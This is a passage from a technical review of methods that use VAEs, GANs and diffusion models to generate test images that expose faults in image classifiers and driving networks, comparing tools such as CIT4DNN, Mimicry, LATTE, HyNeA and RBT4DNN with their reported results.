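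In a network trained with 10% of its images affected, one group of 385 failures on the "no passing" sign lay close to the average latent vector of images with bright borders, and the image at the group's centre did have a bright border. The largest difference from that average in any latent dimension was 0.41, compared with more than 1.09 for every group found in the original network. Mislabelling handwritten digits with thick strokes gave similar results.

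Grouping failures like this is a practical way to reduce thousands of images to a few suspected causes. However, the test was fairly easy. The researchers chose brightness and thickness partly because their VAEs already represented these features, and the search cannot find a fault that depends on a feature the VAE has not learned. On CIFAR-100 photographs, their VAEs produced only blurred images, so the researchers could not use them to test a network.

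The gradient also helped less in finding the fault than one might expect. For a network with 30% of its training images affected, about 1,000 of 2,000 randomly generated "no passing" signs had bright borders, and the search raised this to only about 1,200.

### Feedback compared with coverage

Feedback shows what a particular network relies on. Chen and colleagues tested two networks with their tool, Detect. Both networks were more than 99% accurate at recognising glasses in photographs of faces. Detect changed one StyleGAN value at a time and recorded the changes that strongly affected the network's confidence. A vision-language model then classified each change as concerning either the glasses or something irrelevant, such as the lighting. For one network, 329 of 415 influential changes concerned the glasses, but for the other only 55 of 168 did. Latent-space coverage would be the same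 for both networks, so it could not reveal this difference.

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) criticises CIT4DNN for this reason, arguing that it does not target a model's weaknesses and that rare inputs may not expose any. A search can also expose weaknesses without reaching rare inputs. Zhao and colleagues used a 64-dimensional latent space for digits, where a typical latent vector lies at a distance of about 8 from the origin and the shell for a density of 0.9999 runs from about 5.4 to 10.9. A seed at a typical distance therefore stays inside that shell if it moves by 1.6.

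The gradient search starts even closer to the centre. Speth and colleagues drew each of the 16 starting coordinates uniformly between −1 and 1, which typically puts the starting point 2.3 from the centre. More than 99% of draws from the prior lie farther out. In one experiment they started every search at the origin, where the network recognised all 43 signs. Moving each coordinate by at most 0.5 made it fail on 65% of them. These points are rare only in that they lie unusually close to the centre.

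Some searches are designed to move towards typical images. Speth and colleagues describe an earlier search by Byun and others that rewards uncertain predictions and closeness to the centre of the latent space. Merabishvili and colleagues used truncation, which moves a StyleGAN image towards the average, and stopped as soon as the prediction changed. Reviewers accepted 19 of 25 of the resulting images as valid for MNIST, all 25 for Fashion-MNIST and 16 of 25 for CIFAR-10, so a network can evidently fail on images that are more typical than their seeds.

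A feedback-guided search can also find the same weakness repeatedly. If the nearest misclassification for most 4s is as a 9, a thousand seeds may produce a thousand versions of that problem and miss a fault slightly farther away. Duan and colleagues similarly criticise Mimicry, a search tool for StyleGAN, saying that its repeated optimisation biases it towards specific solutions. Using varied seeds and grouping the failures afterwards reduces the problem but does not show which regions the search missed.

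Dola and colleagues object that tools such as SINVAD do not measure how much of the latent space their tests cover. A tester who stops finding failures cannot tell whether the network is sound or the search has missed the regions where it fails. The failure rate does not settle this either, because it depends on the search settings. For the simple traffic-sign network, raising the limit $\epsilon$ from 0.25 to 1 increased the rate from 48% to 91%.

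A tester could combine the two approaches by starting a gradient search from each row of a CIT4DNN array and keeping the latent vector within that row's intervals and the chosen rare zone. Speth and colleagues' search already confines each coordinate to an interval, so the main addition would be a limit on the distance from the origin. The test set would still include every combination, but with images that are difficult for the network instead of arbitrary ones.

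## What is gained by combining two points in the latent space?

A search that changes a latent vector at random can only find the changes that cause a mistake by trial and error. A second latent vector, from an image of another class, gives the search a direction. If the network classifies both images correctly, its prediction must change somewhere on the line between them. Mimicry searches for the mixture of the two vectors that puts the image on the boundary between classes, while LATTE takes a single step of fixed length. Merabishvili and colleagues pull the vectors towards the generator's average before combining them.

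### What lies between two latent vectors

The mixture $(1-\lambda)z_a + \lambda z_b$ does not always decode to a blend of its two endpoints. In a latent space that covers all ten digits, the line from a 0 to a 7 may cross the region for 4, as *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) points out. The decoder then produces a clear 4. If the seed was the 0, a prediction-flip oracle records a failure even though the network correctly classifies the image as a 4.

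The paper aims to make images ambiguous between two chosen classes, so it trains a separate autoencoder for each pair. It also recommends using only pairs for which an ambiguous image could exist. A vehicle might be either a pick-up or an SUV, but it is hard to picture one that might be either an SUV or a bicycle.

Mixing also moves a latent vector inwards. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ are independent samples from a standard normal prior with $k$ dimensions, the mixture has an expected squared length of

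$$\left((1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2\right)k$$

At $\lambda = 0.3$, the mixture's expected squared distance from the origin is $0.58k$, so the mixture typically lies at 76% of the usual distance. At the halfway point, it lies at 71%. In 100 dimensions, an ordinary sample lies about 10 from the origin and the halfway point about 7.1. The shell for a density of 0.9999 starts at about 7.4, so Dola and colleagues would class the halfway point as rare because it is unusually close to the centre. Mixing ordinary samples does not produce points in the outer zone, where several features are extreme at once.

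This calculation works only with a standard normal prior. Mimicry and the truncation study mix StyleGAN's intermediate vectors, and LATTE uses a VQ-VAE, so none of them has a simple formula for how rare its tests are.

### How Mimicry mixes two images

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) presents Mimicry, a tool for finding boundary inputs, to which the network gives nearly equal probabilities for two classes. Mimicry uses a StyleGAN that takes a class as input and feeds a vector $w$ into each layer of the generator. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control textures and finer structure, and the rest control colour. Replacing a blue car's $w$ with a white truck's in only the last layers should therefore change the car's colour, while replacing it in the first layers should change its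 shape.

Mimicry draws a latent vector $w_0$ for the class that the tester wants to examine and runs the network on the decoded image. If the network already misclassifies the image, Mimicry draws another, since that input is a failure without any search. Otherwise it looks up the class that the network ranks second and generates a vector $w_g$ of that class. It then mixes the two:

$$w' = \kappa\, w_0 + (1-\kappa)\, w_g$$

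Each layer has its own weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random sets of weights and improves them against two objectives, both of which it minimises. The first measures how far the network is from a tie:

$$\frac{|P(c_0) - P(c_g)|}{P(c_0) + P(c_g)}$$

Here $P(c_0)$ and $P(c_g)$ are the network's probabilities for the source class and the target class. The second objective, $1 - d/\sqrt{n}$, rewards sets of weights that differ from earlier ones, where $n$ is the number of weights and $d$ is the distance from the new set to the nearest earlier one.

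Suppose that the seed is a 7, that the network ranks 1 second, and that the generator has only three layers. With invented probabilities, two candidates might look like this:

| Candidate | Weights (shape, texture, colour) | Probability of 7 | Probability of 1 | First objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Candidate A is nearly on the boundary because the shape layers distinguish a 7 from a 1. Candidate B changes the texture and colour, which has little effect. The network still classifies A as a 7, so A is a good boundary input but not a failure.

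The first objective can reach its best score, zero, even when the network favors a third class, such as when it gives 0.1 to each of the two classes and 0.8 to the third. Mimicry reduces this risk by letting the target class change during the search when another boundary is closer.

The second objective compares weights, not images, and two different sets of weights may produce almost the same image. On CIFAR-10, the weights gathered near 0 and 1 with this objective and spread more evenly without it. This is expected because sets of weights are farthest apart when each weight is at one of its limits. When the weights are near 0 or 1, Mimicry mostly swaps whole layers between the two images instead of blending them.

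### Does Mimicry reach the boundary?

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with SINVAD, which runs a genetic search in a VAE's latent space, and with DeepJanus, which moves the control points of a digit's or garment's outline. They tested a WideResNet on each of the five datasets. From ImageNet they used only ten classes, seven of fish (including sharks and rays) and three of birds. Each tool had to produce ten candidates per class and could run the network up to 15,000 times for each candidate, or 1.5 million times per dataset.

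They measured the distance between the network's probabilities and a tie between two classes at 0.5 each. A completely confident prediction is 0.71 away. Candidate A would be about 0.10 away if the remaining probability all went to one other class. Mimicry's candidates were closer to a tie than SINVAD's on all five datasets, although the difference on MNIST could easily be due to chance (p = 0.283). On the other four, every p-value was below 0.000001.

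This result is almost guaranteed, because Mimicry minimises nearly the same quantity that the result measures. SINVAD looks for the input nearest to the seed that changes the prediction. That input tends to lie near a decision boundary, but the classes need not be tied there.

The researchers also counted candidates for which the source class was no longer among the network's top two predictions. Such an image says little about the boundary of the class that the tester wanted to examine. (This share should be low, unlike the similarly named escape rate in the SINVAD experiments, which counted searches that reached their target.)

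| Dataset | Mimicry | SINVAD | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.30 | not applicable |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | 0.07 | 0.59 | not applicable |

On ImageNet, SINVAD left the source class in 59% of cases and Mimicry in 7%. Mixing with a chosen class probably explains some of this gap, but the difference in generators may explain much of it. SINVAD starts by encoding a real photograph, and a simple VAE blurs photographs so much that a classifier's accuracy can fall by half before any search begins. The search may therefore start from an image that has already lost its class. Weißl and colleagues also observed that SINVAD mostly blurred the complex images, while Mimicry changed their content.

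SINVAD also did not use its full budget, because it shrinks its mutations when progress stalls and eventually stops. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it stopped as early as its settings allowed. Per 15,000 predictions, it was about 24 times as fast as Mimicry on MNIST (3.3 seconds versus 79) and 53 times as fast on ImageNet. A tester with a fixed amount of time could restart SINVAD many times for each Mimicry run, but nobody has compared them this way.

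Mimicry covered different target classes significantly better than SINVAD only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although the paper's summary of these results states the advantage without this limit. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the one-sided tests gave p-values of 0.986 and 0.998, which means SINVAD spread its candidates more evenly. Weißl and colleagues argue, reasonably, that an even spread is not always desirable, since a 7 has a natural boundary with a 1 but hardly with an 8.

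### LATTE takes a single step

LATTE, the method of Duan and colleagues, generates tests without a search. It encodes a seed with a VQ-VAE, picks another class at random, and encodes a random example of that class, called the anchor. It then moves the seed's code partway towards the anchor's, replaces each resulting vector with the nearest entry in the codebook, and decodes the result. Each pair of seed and anchor gives one test, and using a new anchor moves the seed's code in a new direction.

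Duan and colleagues do not write out the formula for this step, but their earlier paper, *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, does so for its tool ARGUS. The formula is the same mixture as before, $(1-\lambda)z_a + \lambda z_b$, where $z_a$ is the seed's code and $z_b$ is the anchor's.

LATTE divides the line into ten equal parts and by default takes three of them, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.3$.

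The codebook makes the effect of a step uneven. Suppose a codebook has entries at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and one part of the code is 0 for the seed and 3 for the anchor. A 10% step towards the anchor gives 0.3, which the quantiser rounds back to 0, so that part doesn't change, but a 30% step gives 0.9, which it rounds to 1. A small step therefore changes some parts of the image and leaves others unchanged.

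A VQ-VAE also usually stores its code as a grid that follows the layout of the image. Mixing two grids position by position may look more like a faint overlay of two pictures than a gradual change of slant or thickness. Whether this happens in LATTE depends on how much of the image each position covers.

LATTE does not use the network under test, so its images, like those of CIT4DNN, can be reused for any network trained for the same task. The step is the same size for every seed, so a badly written 4 that is already almost a 9 moves as far as a perfect 4 and may become a real 9.

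### How many failures does LATTE find?

Duan and colleagues used a prediction-flip oracle and ran 10,000 tests for each of 100 seeds that the network classified correctly. The table gives the average number of changed predictions per 10,000 tests.

| Network | Dataset | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 322 | 2,451 | 2,982 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
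| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 612 | 4,062 | 4,802 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 942 | 5,614 | 6,137 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

LATTE found 6.5 to 9.6 times as many failures as SINVAD, but only 9% to 29% more than Mimicry. It found at least one failure for every seed, while Mimicry did so for 98% or 99% of seeds and SINVAD for 29% to 44%. LATTE was also the fastest. On MNIST, 10,000 tests took under 9 seconds, compared with about 12 for SINVAD and 39 for Mimicry.

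The times suggest that the comparison does not use Mimicry as its developers intended. In their experiments, Mimicry needed up to 15,000 predictions and 79 seconds to finish one candidate. It could not finish 10,000 candidates in 39 seconds, so the count probably includes intermediate images from each search. Mimicry is also designed to find a tie, so even a perfect search can end just short of the boundary, with an image that is not counted here.

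Duan and colleagues measured the distance between each test and its seed with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model that turns a picture into a list of features. LATTE had the lowest average distance on all three datasets. On MNIST it averaged 0.112, against 0.135 for SINVAD and 0.159 for Mimicry. The spread within each method was about 0.05 to 0.07, so the methods overlap considerably. A small distance also does not prove that the class has stayed the same, because a few pixels can close the top of a 4 and make it a 9.

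For the differential oracle, each method produced 10,000 tests, and Duan and colleagues counted how often two networks disagreed. The last column gives the most disagreements that 10,000 real test images could cause, calculated from the two networks' error rates.

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE | Limit for real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 264 | 718 | 2,756 | 229 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 | 1,418 |
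| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 | 826 |

LATTE found 1.8 to 3.8 times as many disagreements as CIT4DNN, but its lead on MNIST may be overstated. CIT4DNN's rates in the comparison for Fashion-MNIST (27.0%) and SVHN (24.6%) match those that Dola and colleagues reported for their rarest zone. On MNIST, CIT4DNN's rate in the comparison is only 7.2%, while they reported 19.6% for that zone. Against 19.6%, LATTE's lead would shrink from 3.8 times to 1.4 times.

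LATTE's own rates are also suspiciously high. Two SVHN classifiers, each about 96% accurate, disagreed on half of its images, though they could disagree on at most about 8% of real ones. Images that lie between two digits would cause this, and so would flaws in the decoder.

LATTE's disagreements covered more pairs of classes than those of the other tools, even when Duan and colleagues drew the same number of failures from each tool. This helps a tester who wants to know which classes a network confuses. The wider coverage follows partly from LATTE's design, because it picks the anchor's class at random and so pushes each seed towards every other class equally often.

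### How much depends on the length of the step?

Duan and colleagues tried steps from one tenth to five tenths of the way to the anchor. Failures rose with step length but began to level off at three or four tenths, while the drift kept growing, to about 0.29 on MNIST at the longest step. They chose three tenths as a compromise. At five tenths, the two images contribute equally, so there is no good reason to treat the seed's class as the correct label. Beyond that, the images came to resemble the anchor more than the seed.

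The ARGUS experiments give the error rate at three step lengths:

| Network | Dataset | 10% of the way | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 23.5% | 32.2% | 45.6% |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 20.9% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 40.1% | 55.1% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 29.4% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 38.1% | 46.2% | 61.4% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 36.6% | 49.2% | 62.8% |

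Even the shortest step changed more than a fifth of the predictions. Extending a straight line fitted to each row back to a step of zero gives error rates between 9% and 25%. This is only a rough guide, because the true curve may bend and ARGUS trained its generator separately for each step length. But it suggests that encoding and decoding an image might change many predictions without any mixing. Running the seeds through the VQ-VAE with a step of zero would show how many, but neither paper reports doing so.

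Another problem is that LATTE's failure counts for the larger networks (VGG16, ResNet18, VGG19 and ResNet50) match the ARGUS error rates to the last digit. For VGG16, LATTE reports 5,513 failures per 10,000 tests and ARGUS reports an error rate of 55.13%. Separate experiments would almost never agree this exactly on four networks, and the two papers describe different setups. ARGUS used 10 seeds per dataset and 50 ImageNet classes, LATTE used 100 seeds and all 1,000 classes, and only ARGUS trained its generator against two discriminators.

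One explanation is that the later table reuses the earlier results, in which case LATTE and its competitors started from different seeds on these networks. The LeNet-5 figures are also inconsistent. The main results give 2,875 failures at the default step, but the discussion of step length gives more than 4,300, which is in line with the 43.75% for ARGUS. Until Duan and colleagues explain these discrepancies, the modest lead over Mimicry is uncertain.

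### Is it the mixing or the generator?

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they compared complete tools, each with its usual generator, rather than search strategies alone. Mimicry uses a StyleGAN, SINVAD and CIT4DNN use VAEs, and LATTE uses a VQ-VAE. A better generator could keep an image closer to its seed, and a worse one could cause extra failures.

The best available evidence comes from an ARGUS experiment on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10 and a step of 20%. The error rate fell from 40.0% to 32.3% when a standard VAE replaced the VQ-VAE, and to 36.9% when the discriminators were left out. Both changes also made the images much less like their seeds, raising the average squared pixel difference from 0.008 to 0.024 and 0.030 respectively. So the VQ-VAE helps, but most of the failures remain without it. The LATTE paper also compares generators, but only on image quality, not on the failures they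 lead to.

None of these experiments replaces the anchor with a random direction. A tester could move each seed the same distance through the same VQ-VAE, once towards an image of another class and once in a random direction. If the random steps caused nearly as many failures, the anchors would matter little. That would surprise me, since most random directions do not lead towards another class, but the claim that anchors help depends on this comparison.

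### Pulling latent vectors towards the average

Merabishvili and colleagues kept the generator fixed and changed one setting, truncation. The truncated vector $\bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$ equals $(1-\psi)\bar{w} + \psi w$, so truncation also mixes two points, the latent vector $w$ and the average latent vector $\bar{w}$. At $\psi = 1$ the image is unchanged, and lower values make it more typical.

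One of the two methods truncates a seed, picks the rival classes that the network gives the highest probability, and mixes the seed with a vector from a rival class. It uses a binary search to look for the smallest share of the rival that changes the prediction. The search starts at a share of 0.5, then tries 0.25 if the prediction changes or 0.75 if it doesn't, and keeps halving the interval. Ten steps locate the change to within a thousandth, which takes far less computation than 15,000 predictions. But the method uses one share for all the chosen layers, and it can miss the first change if the prediction switches back and forth along the line.

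The other method lowers $\psi$ in stages, without mixing in a rival, and stops at the first value that changes the prediction. Lowering $\psi$ makes the image more typical, but it can also remove the class, because in this type of StyleGAN the class affects the image only through $w$. If $\bar{w}$ is an average over all classes, moving $w$ towards it weakens the class along with everything else $w$ encodes.

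Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of the mixing method. Normally they discarded a seed if the network did not classify it correctly and confidently at $\psi = 1$. The adaptive version instead lowers $\psi$ step by step, to a minimum of 0.5, until the seed passes. Seeds that pass only at a lower $\psi$ tend to lie near a boundary, and they produced 12 of the 15 valid failures on MNIST.

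### Which version works best?

Each condition ran until it had about 25 images with a changed prediction. Two people then decided together whether each image was a valid example of its class. The study's fault rate is the number of accepted images divided by the number of seeds tried. On MNIST, adaptive mixing produced 15 accepted images from 161 seeds, a fault rate of 9.3%.

| Dataset | Mixing, no truncation | Mixing, best fixed $\psi$ | Mixing, adaptive $\psi$ | Truncation alone |
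|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.2% (11 of 504) | 4.4% (20 of 455) | **9.3%** (15 of 161) | 3.8% (19 of 499) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.3% (23 of 431) | 6.1% (24 of 392) | 13.0% (22 of 169) | **26.9%** (25 of 93) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.7% (13 of 275) | **13.6%** (16 of 118) | 5.1% (13 of 255) | 6.0% (16 of 266) |

The best fixed value was 0.6 for the first two datasets and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A different version performed best on each dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, truncation alone had twice the fault rate of the best mixing method, although the abstract states that mixing detects more faults than truncation alone.

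The fault rate depends on both how many seeds it takes to change a prediction and how many of the changed images people accept. On MNIST, a fixed $\psi$ of 0.6 reduced the number of seeds only slightly, from 504 to 455, but raised the number of accepted images from 11 to 20. Adaptive mixing cut the number of seeds by two thirds but raised the number of accepted images only from 11 to 15.

With 25 images per condition, many of these differences are uncertain. An acceptance rate of 15 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 77%. The increase from 11 to 20 is the largest of several comparisons. An increase that large would arise by chance about one time in 50 in a single comparison, and more often among several. The fault rate is also measured per seed, so it doesn't account for computing time, and each seed takes longer when the method searches several rival classes.

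A fixed truncation makes the accepted images somewhat less varied. On CIFAR-10, the average perceptual difference between them fell from 0.42 without truncation to 0.34 at $\psi = 0.5$. On MNIST it fell from 0.19 to 0.14, although adaptive mixing raised it to 0.25.

The study also required mixed images to be far more similar to their seeds than LATTE or ARGUS did. Each had to score at least 0.95 against its truncated seed on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which 1 means identical. ARGUS images made with a 30% step averaged about 0.87 on MNIST, 0.65 on CIFAR-10 and 0.58 on ImageNet, so most would probably have failed this check.

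### Towards typical inputs or away from them?

Merabishvili and colleagues obtained more usable failures by moving towards typical images, while Dola and colleagues obtained more failures by moving away from them. Both results can be correct, because the first group counted only images that people accepted and the second counted every disagreement between two networks.

How much the validity of the images matters depends on the dataset. On MNIST, CIT4DNN's tests caused disagreements 5.2% of the time in the central 99% of the latent space and 19.6% of the time in the rarest zone. The rarest zone would still yield more valid failures per test as long as its failures were at least 27% as likely to be valid as those from the centre. This threshold is 76% on SVHN and 90% on Fashion-MNIST, where a slight loss of image quality in the rarest zone would cancel its advantage.

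A truncated image looks typical because every feature is close to average, but hardly any sample is average in every respect. In a VAE with 30 latent dimensions, an ordinary vector has a length of about 5.4. Halving it gives 2.7, which is below the inner limit of 2.95 for a density of 0.9999. CIT4DNN would therefore class the result as rare and could generate it as a test from its inner zone, so truncation conflicts only with CIT4DNN's outer zone.

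A failure on a plain, well-drawn digit is hard to dismiss as a fault of the generator, while a failure on an extreme digit may reveal a condition that the training data barely covered. StyleGAN would allow a direct comparison of the two kinds, since a $\psi$ above 1 pushes an image away from the average. A tester could run the same mixing search at values from 0.5 to 1.5 and have people judge the failures without knowing which value produced each one.

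## Do diffusion models and text prompts extend the approach to realistic images?

Most of the methods so far work best on small, simple images. Basic VAEs blur photographs, and GANs that can generate photographs are slow to train. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) reports that a GAN that generates ImageNet pictures took 15 days to train. Diffusion models produce more convincing photographs, and many take a written description as input. A tester can therefore ask for a rare scene in words instead of searching the latent space for it.

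### What a search can change

A basic diffusion model starts from noise as large as the image. Latent diffusion models avoid this by training an autoencoder to compress images and running the diffusion process on the compressed codes. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used latent diffusion model, represents a 512 by 512 pixel colour image as a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position. The grid has 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image but far more than the nine latent dimensions of CIT4DNN's digit VAE.

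A search can change the starting noise, which affects the layout and details of the picture. It can also encode a real photograph, alter the compressed code and decode the result. It can change the embedding, which is the list of numbers the model makes from a prompt or class label. An embedding doesn't have to match any sentence, so a search may reach images that nobody would have thought to describe. Finally, a search can alter the denoising steps, for example by using a second network to adjust the diffusion model's internal values at each step.

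The tester also chooses the guidance scale $s$, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_u$), and combines the two:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_u + s(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

The formula has the same form as the truncation that Merabishvili and colleagues used. The guidance scale is usually above 1, so it exaggerates the effect of the prompt. A high value, like strong truncation, tends to produce images that fit their class better but vary less.

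### Why the radius is less useful

The starting noise has a standard normal prior, so the formulas for the inner and outer radius still apply. In 16,384 dimensions, a typical sample lies about 128 from the origin. The shell for a density of 0.9999 runs from about 125.2 to 130.7, and the outer rare zone ends at about 131.5. Points in the outer zone are only 2% to 3% farther out than a typical sample in Stable Diffusion, compared with at least twice as far out in the nine-dimensional VAE. The difference is spread over thousands of values, so no feature of the picture has to be extreme.

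The prompt is a bigger problem, because it determines much of the content and has no prior. If $c$ is the prompt, the probability of an image $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(x \mid c)$$

The distribution of the noise determines only the second factor, so a prompt for a bus lying on its side can produce a rare scene from ordinary noise. Nobody has a distribution over prompts that matches how often each scene occurs in use.

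Covering the noise systematically is also impractical. With 20 intervals per dimension, there are about 5.9 quadrillion three-way combinations, compared with 672,000 for the digit VAE.

### VAEs, GANs and diffusion models compared

Maryam and colleagues ran the same genetic search with all three types of model. They tested classifiers for MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and treated two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas, as separate tasks. Each model produced 100 seeds per task, and the search continued only from those the classifier classified correctly. The VAEs encoded real test images, while the GANs and Stable Diffusion started from random noise and a requested class.

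The search works much like SINVAD's, with a population of 25 latent vectors, but its fitness is the probability of the expected class minus the highest probability for any wrong class. It stops when this difference becomes negative. If a round brings no improvement, the search doubles the size of the random noise it adds. Each search ran for up to 250 rounds.

The researchers tried two starting sizes for the noise, a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the range of latent values. For standard normal values, the larger size is about 0.01 per coordinate. Fourteen rounds, the average for the diffusion model on CIFAR-10, would change the distance from the origin by only about 0.1 unless the search had to double its steps several times. Most of the failures therefore lie at an ordinary distance from the origin, so the benchmark does not test rare noise.

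Two of the 364 assessors judged each failing image, and the researchers excluded images on which the two disagreed. The table gives the number of useful tests from 100 seeds, meaning images that the classifier got wrong but people recognised as the intended class. Figures in brackets are for the smaller starting size.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 (2) | 42 (5) | 12 (6) |
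| SVHN | 8 (7) | 15 (5) | 4 (15) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 (5) | 5 (4) | 37 (29) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 (9) | 23 (23) | 46 (39) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 (21) | 44 (36) | 63 (65) |

The diffusion model was clearly best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Maryam and colleagues write that it produced up to 32 times as many useful CIFAR-10 tests as the GAN, but their published counts of 37 and 5 make it about seven times. It did badly on MNIST with the larger noise, and they suggest this is because a model trained on colour pictures adapts poorly to grey digits. The VAEs' low ImageNet counts are mostly due to a shortage of seeds, since the classifier recognised only 14 of their 100 teddy bears.

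The compared models differ in training data as well as type. The VAEs and GANs were trained only on the classifier's training set, while Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a very large collection of captioned images. The researchers then fine-tuned it on each dataset, which took only 30 minutes for ImageNet. A GAN with similar pretraining might have done better.

The diffusion model may also have produced fewer useful tests because of its settings. Maryam and colleagues used a guidance scale of 3.5 for the seeds but only 1.4 during the search. The altered images therefore followed the prompt less closely than the seeds, which may explain why some no longer belonged to their original class.

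### Cost per useful test

Stable Diffusion took about 1.9 seconds to generate a CIFAR-10 image, roughly 1,100 times as long as the GAN. Assuming every round generated all 25 images one after another, a search with the larger noise took about 11 minutes with the diffusion model and about one second with the GAN. The total time per useful test was about 26 minutes with the diffusion model and 15 seconds with the GAN.

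The diffusion model, however, requires less human time. On CIFAR-10, people had to look at about 14 failing images from the GAN to find one useful test, compared with 2.4 from the diffusion model. The saving is smaller on ImageNet pizzas, where the GAN needed about 2.3 images per useful test and the diffusion model 1.2. A tester with plenty of assessors and little computing power could reasonably prefer the GAN, even for CIFAR-10.

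### Steering the denoising steps

In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of attempts by following the gradient. Their tool, HyNeA, changes the denoising steps but not the noise or the prompt. It copies parts of the diffusion model into a second network and adds that network's outputs to the original model's internal values. The connections start at zero, so the first image is the one the diffusion model would have produced on its own.

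HyNeA runs the network under test on this image and calculates a loss that measures both how far the prediction is from a chosen wrong answer and how much the pixels have changed since the first image. It then adjusts the copy's weights to reduce the loss and generates the image again, repeating until the network gives that wrong answer. Every test needs its own adjustment of the weights.

On ten ImageNet classes, HyNeA ran the classifier 17 to 25 times per test on average, depending on the classifier, while Mimicry, which mixes StyleGAN vectors, needed about 2,500 runs. But HyNeA still took 64 to 98 seconds per test, compared with 109 to 121 for Mimicry, because it has to calculate the gradient through the whole denoising process. On faces, HyNeA was slower, taking 221 seconds compared with Mimicry's 52, although Mimicry hardly ever changed the prediction there.

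Twenty people judged that 79% of HyNeA's ImageNet tests still showed the original class, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for the diffusion search of Maryam and colleagues. They rated 20 HyNeA images, 20 Mimicry images and only four from the diffusion search. HyNeA's advantage over Mimicry is large enough to take seriously, but four images are too few for a reliable comparison with the diffusion search.

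Weissl and colleagues also tested YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in driving scenes. HyNeA lowered its confidence in the chosen kind of object in every test. However, nobody outside the team rated these images, and HyNeA could have lowered the detector's confidence in a car by erasing the car. The pixel term in the loss discourages erasing a large car in the foreground, but a distant car covers so few pixels that erasing it would barely raise that term.

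### Turning a written requirement into tests

The searches above start from ordinary images and look for a nearby failure. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from written requirements of the form "if the input has these features, then the network shall do this". One example, based on Virginia's traffic law, requires a driving network not to accelerate when a vehicle is ahead in the same lane and within 10 metres.

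The method first labels the training images with terms from a fixed list, such as "in the same lane" or "wearing eyeglasses". For digits, a program measures thickness, slant and height. For driving scenes, the labels come from a graph of the vehicles, lanes and traffic lights in each picture. For faces and animals, a model that answers questions about images checks for each feature.

The next step selects the training images that meet the requirement's condition and captions each one with that condition. The method then fine-tunes Flux, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, on these pairs. To save time and data, it leaves Flux's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Fine-tuning took 52 to 83 minutes per requirement on one GPU, depending on the dataset.

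The tester then prompts the model with the condition, using new random noise for each image, and runs the network under test. An output that breaks the second half of the requirement counts as a violation, as any predicted acceleration above zero does in the driving example. The rule works like a known-label oracle, but it can allow a range of answers. For a picture of an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, any of ImageNet's 59 kinds of bird is acceptable.

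Testers can thus reach rare inputs by describing them in words instead of choosing a radius. For digits and faces, Mozumder and colleagues randomly chose 12 requirements from pairs of features that occur together in less than 1% of the images. One requirement is a 9 that leans far to the left. With a VAE, the tester would have to find the dimension that controls slant, pick an extreme value and hope that the digit remained a 9, whereas with a prompt the tester names both features. The tester can also use the labels to count how often the combination occurs in the training data, without assuming that the data fit a prior.

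However, someone has to think of the combination first. If a network fails on digits with a small gap in the stroke and no term in the prompts describes gaps, they will produce such digits only by chance.

### What the requirements revealed

The generated images met the stated condition 91.9% of the time on average across 19 requirements for digits, faces and driving scenes, but only 82.3% of the time for driving scenes. A separate classifier for each term checked the images. Some of these classifiers were unreliable, and the one for wavy hair was only 70.8% accurate.

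Mozumder and colleagues generated 1,000 tests per requirement, repeated this ten times, and found violations of 17 of the 19 requirements. The digit classifier, which is 99.49% accurate on ordinary test images, passed at least about 97% of the tests for every requirement except the one on very thick 7s. These results do not show how much rarity contributed, because the study included no requirements with common pairs of features for comparison.

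The driving network often failed to slow down for a red or yellow light. The researchers found that the light was usually far down the road in the failing images. They suggest that a developer might add a distance to the requirement, in which case the fault would be in the requirement's wording rather than in the network.

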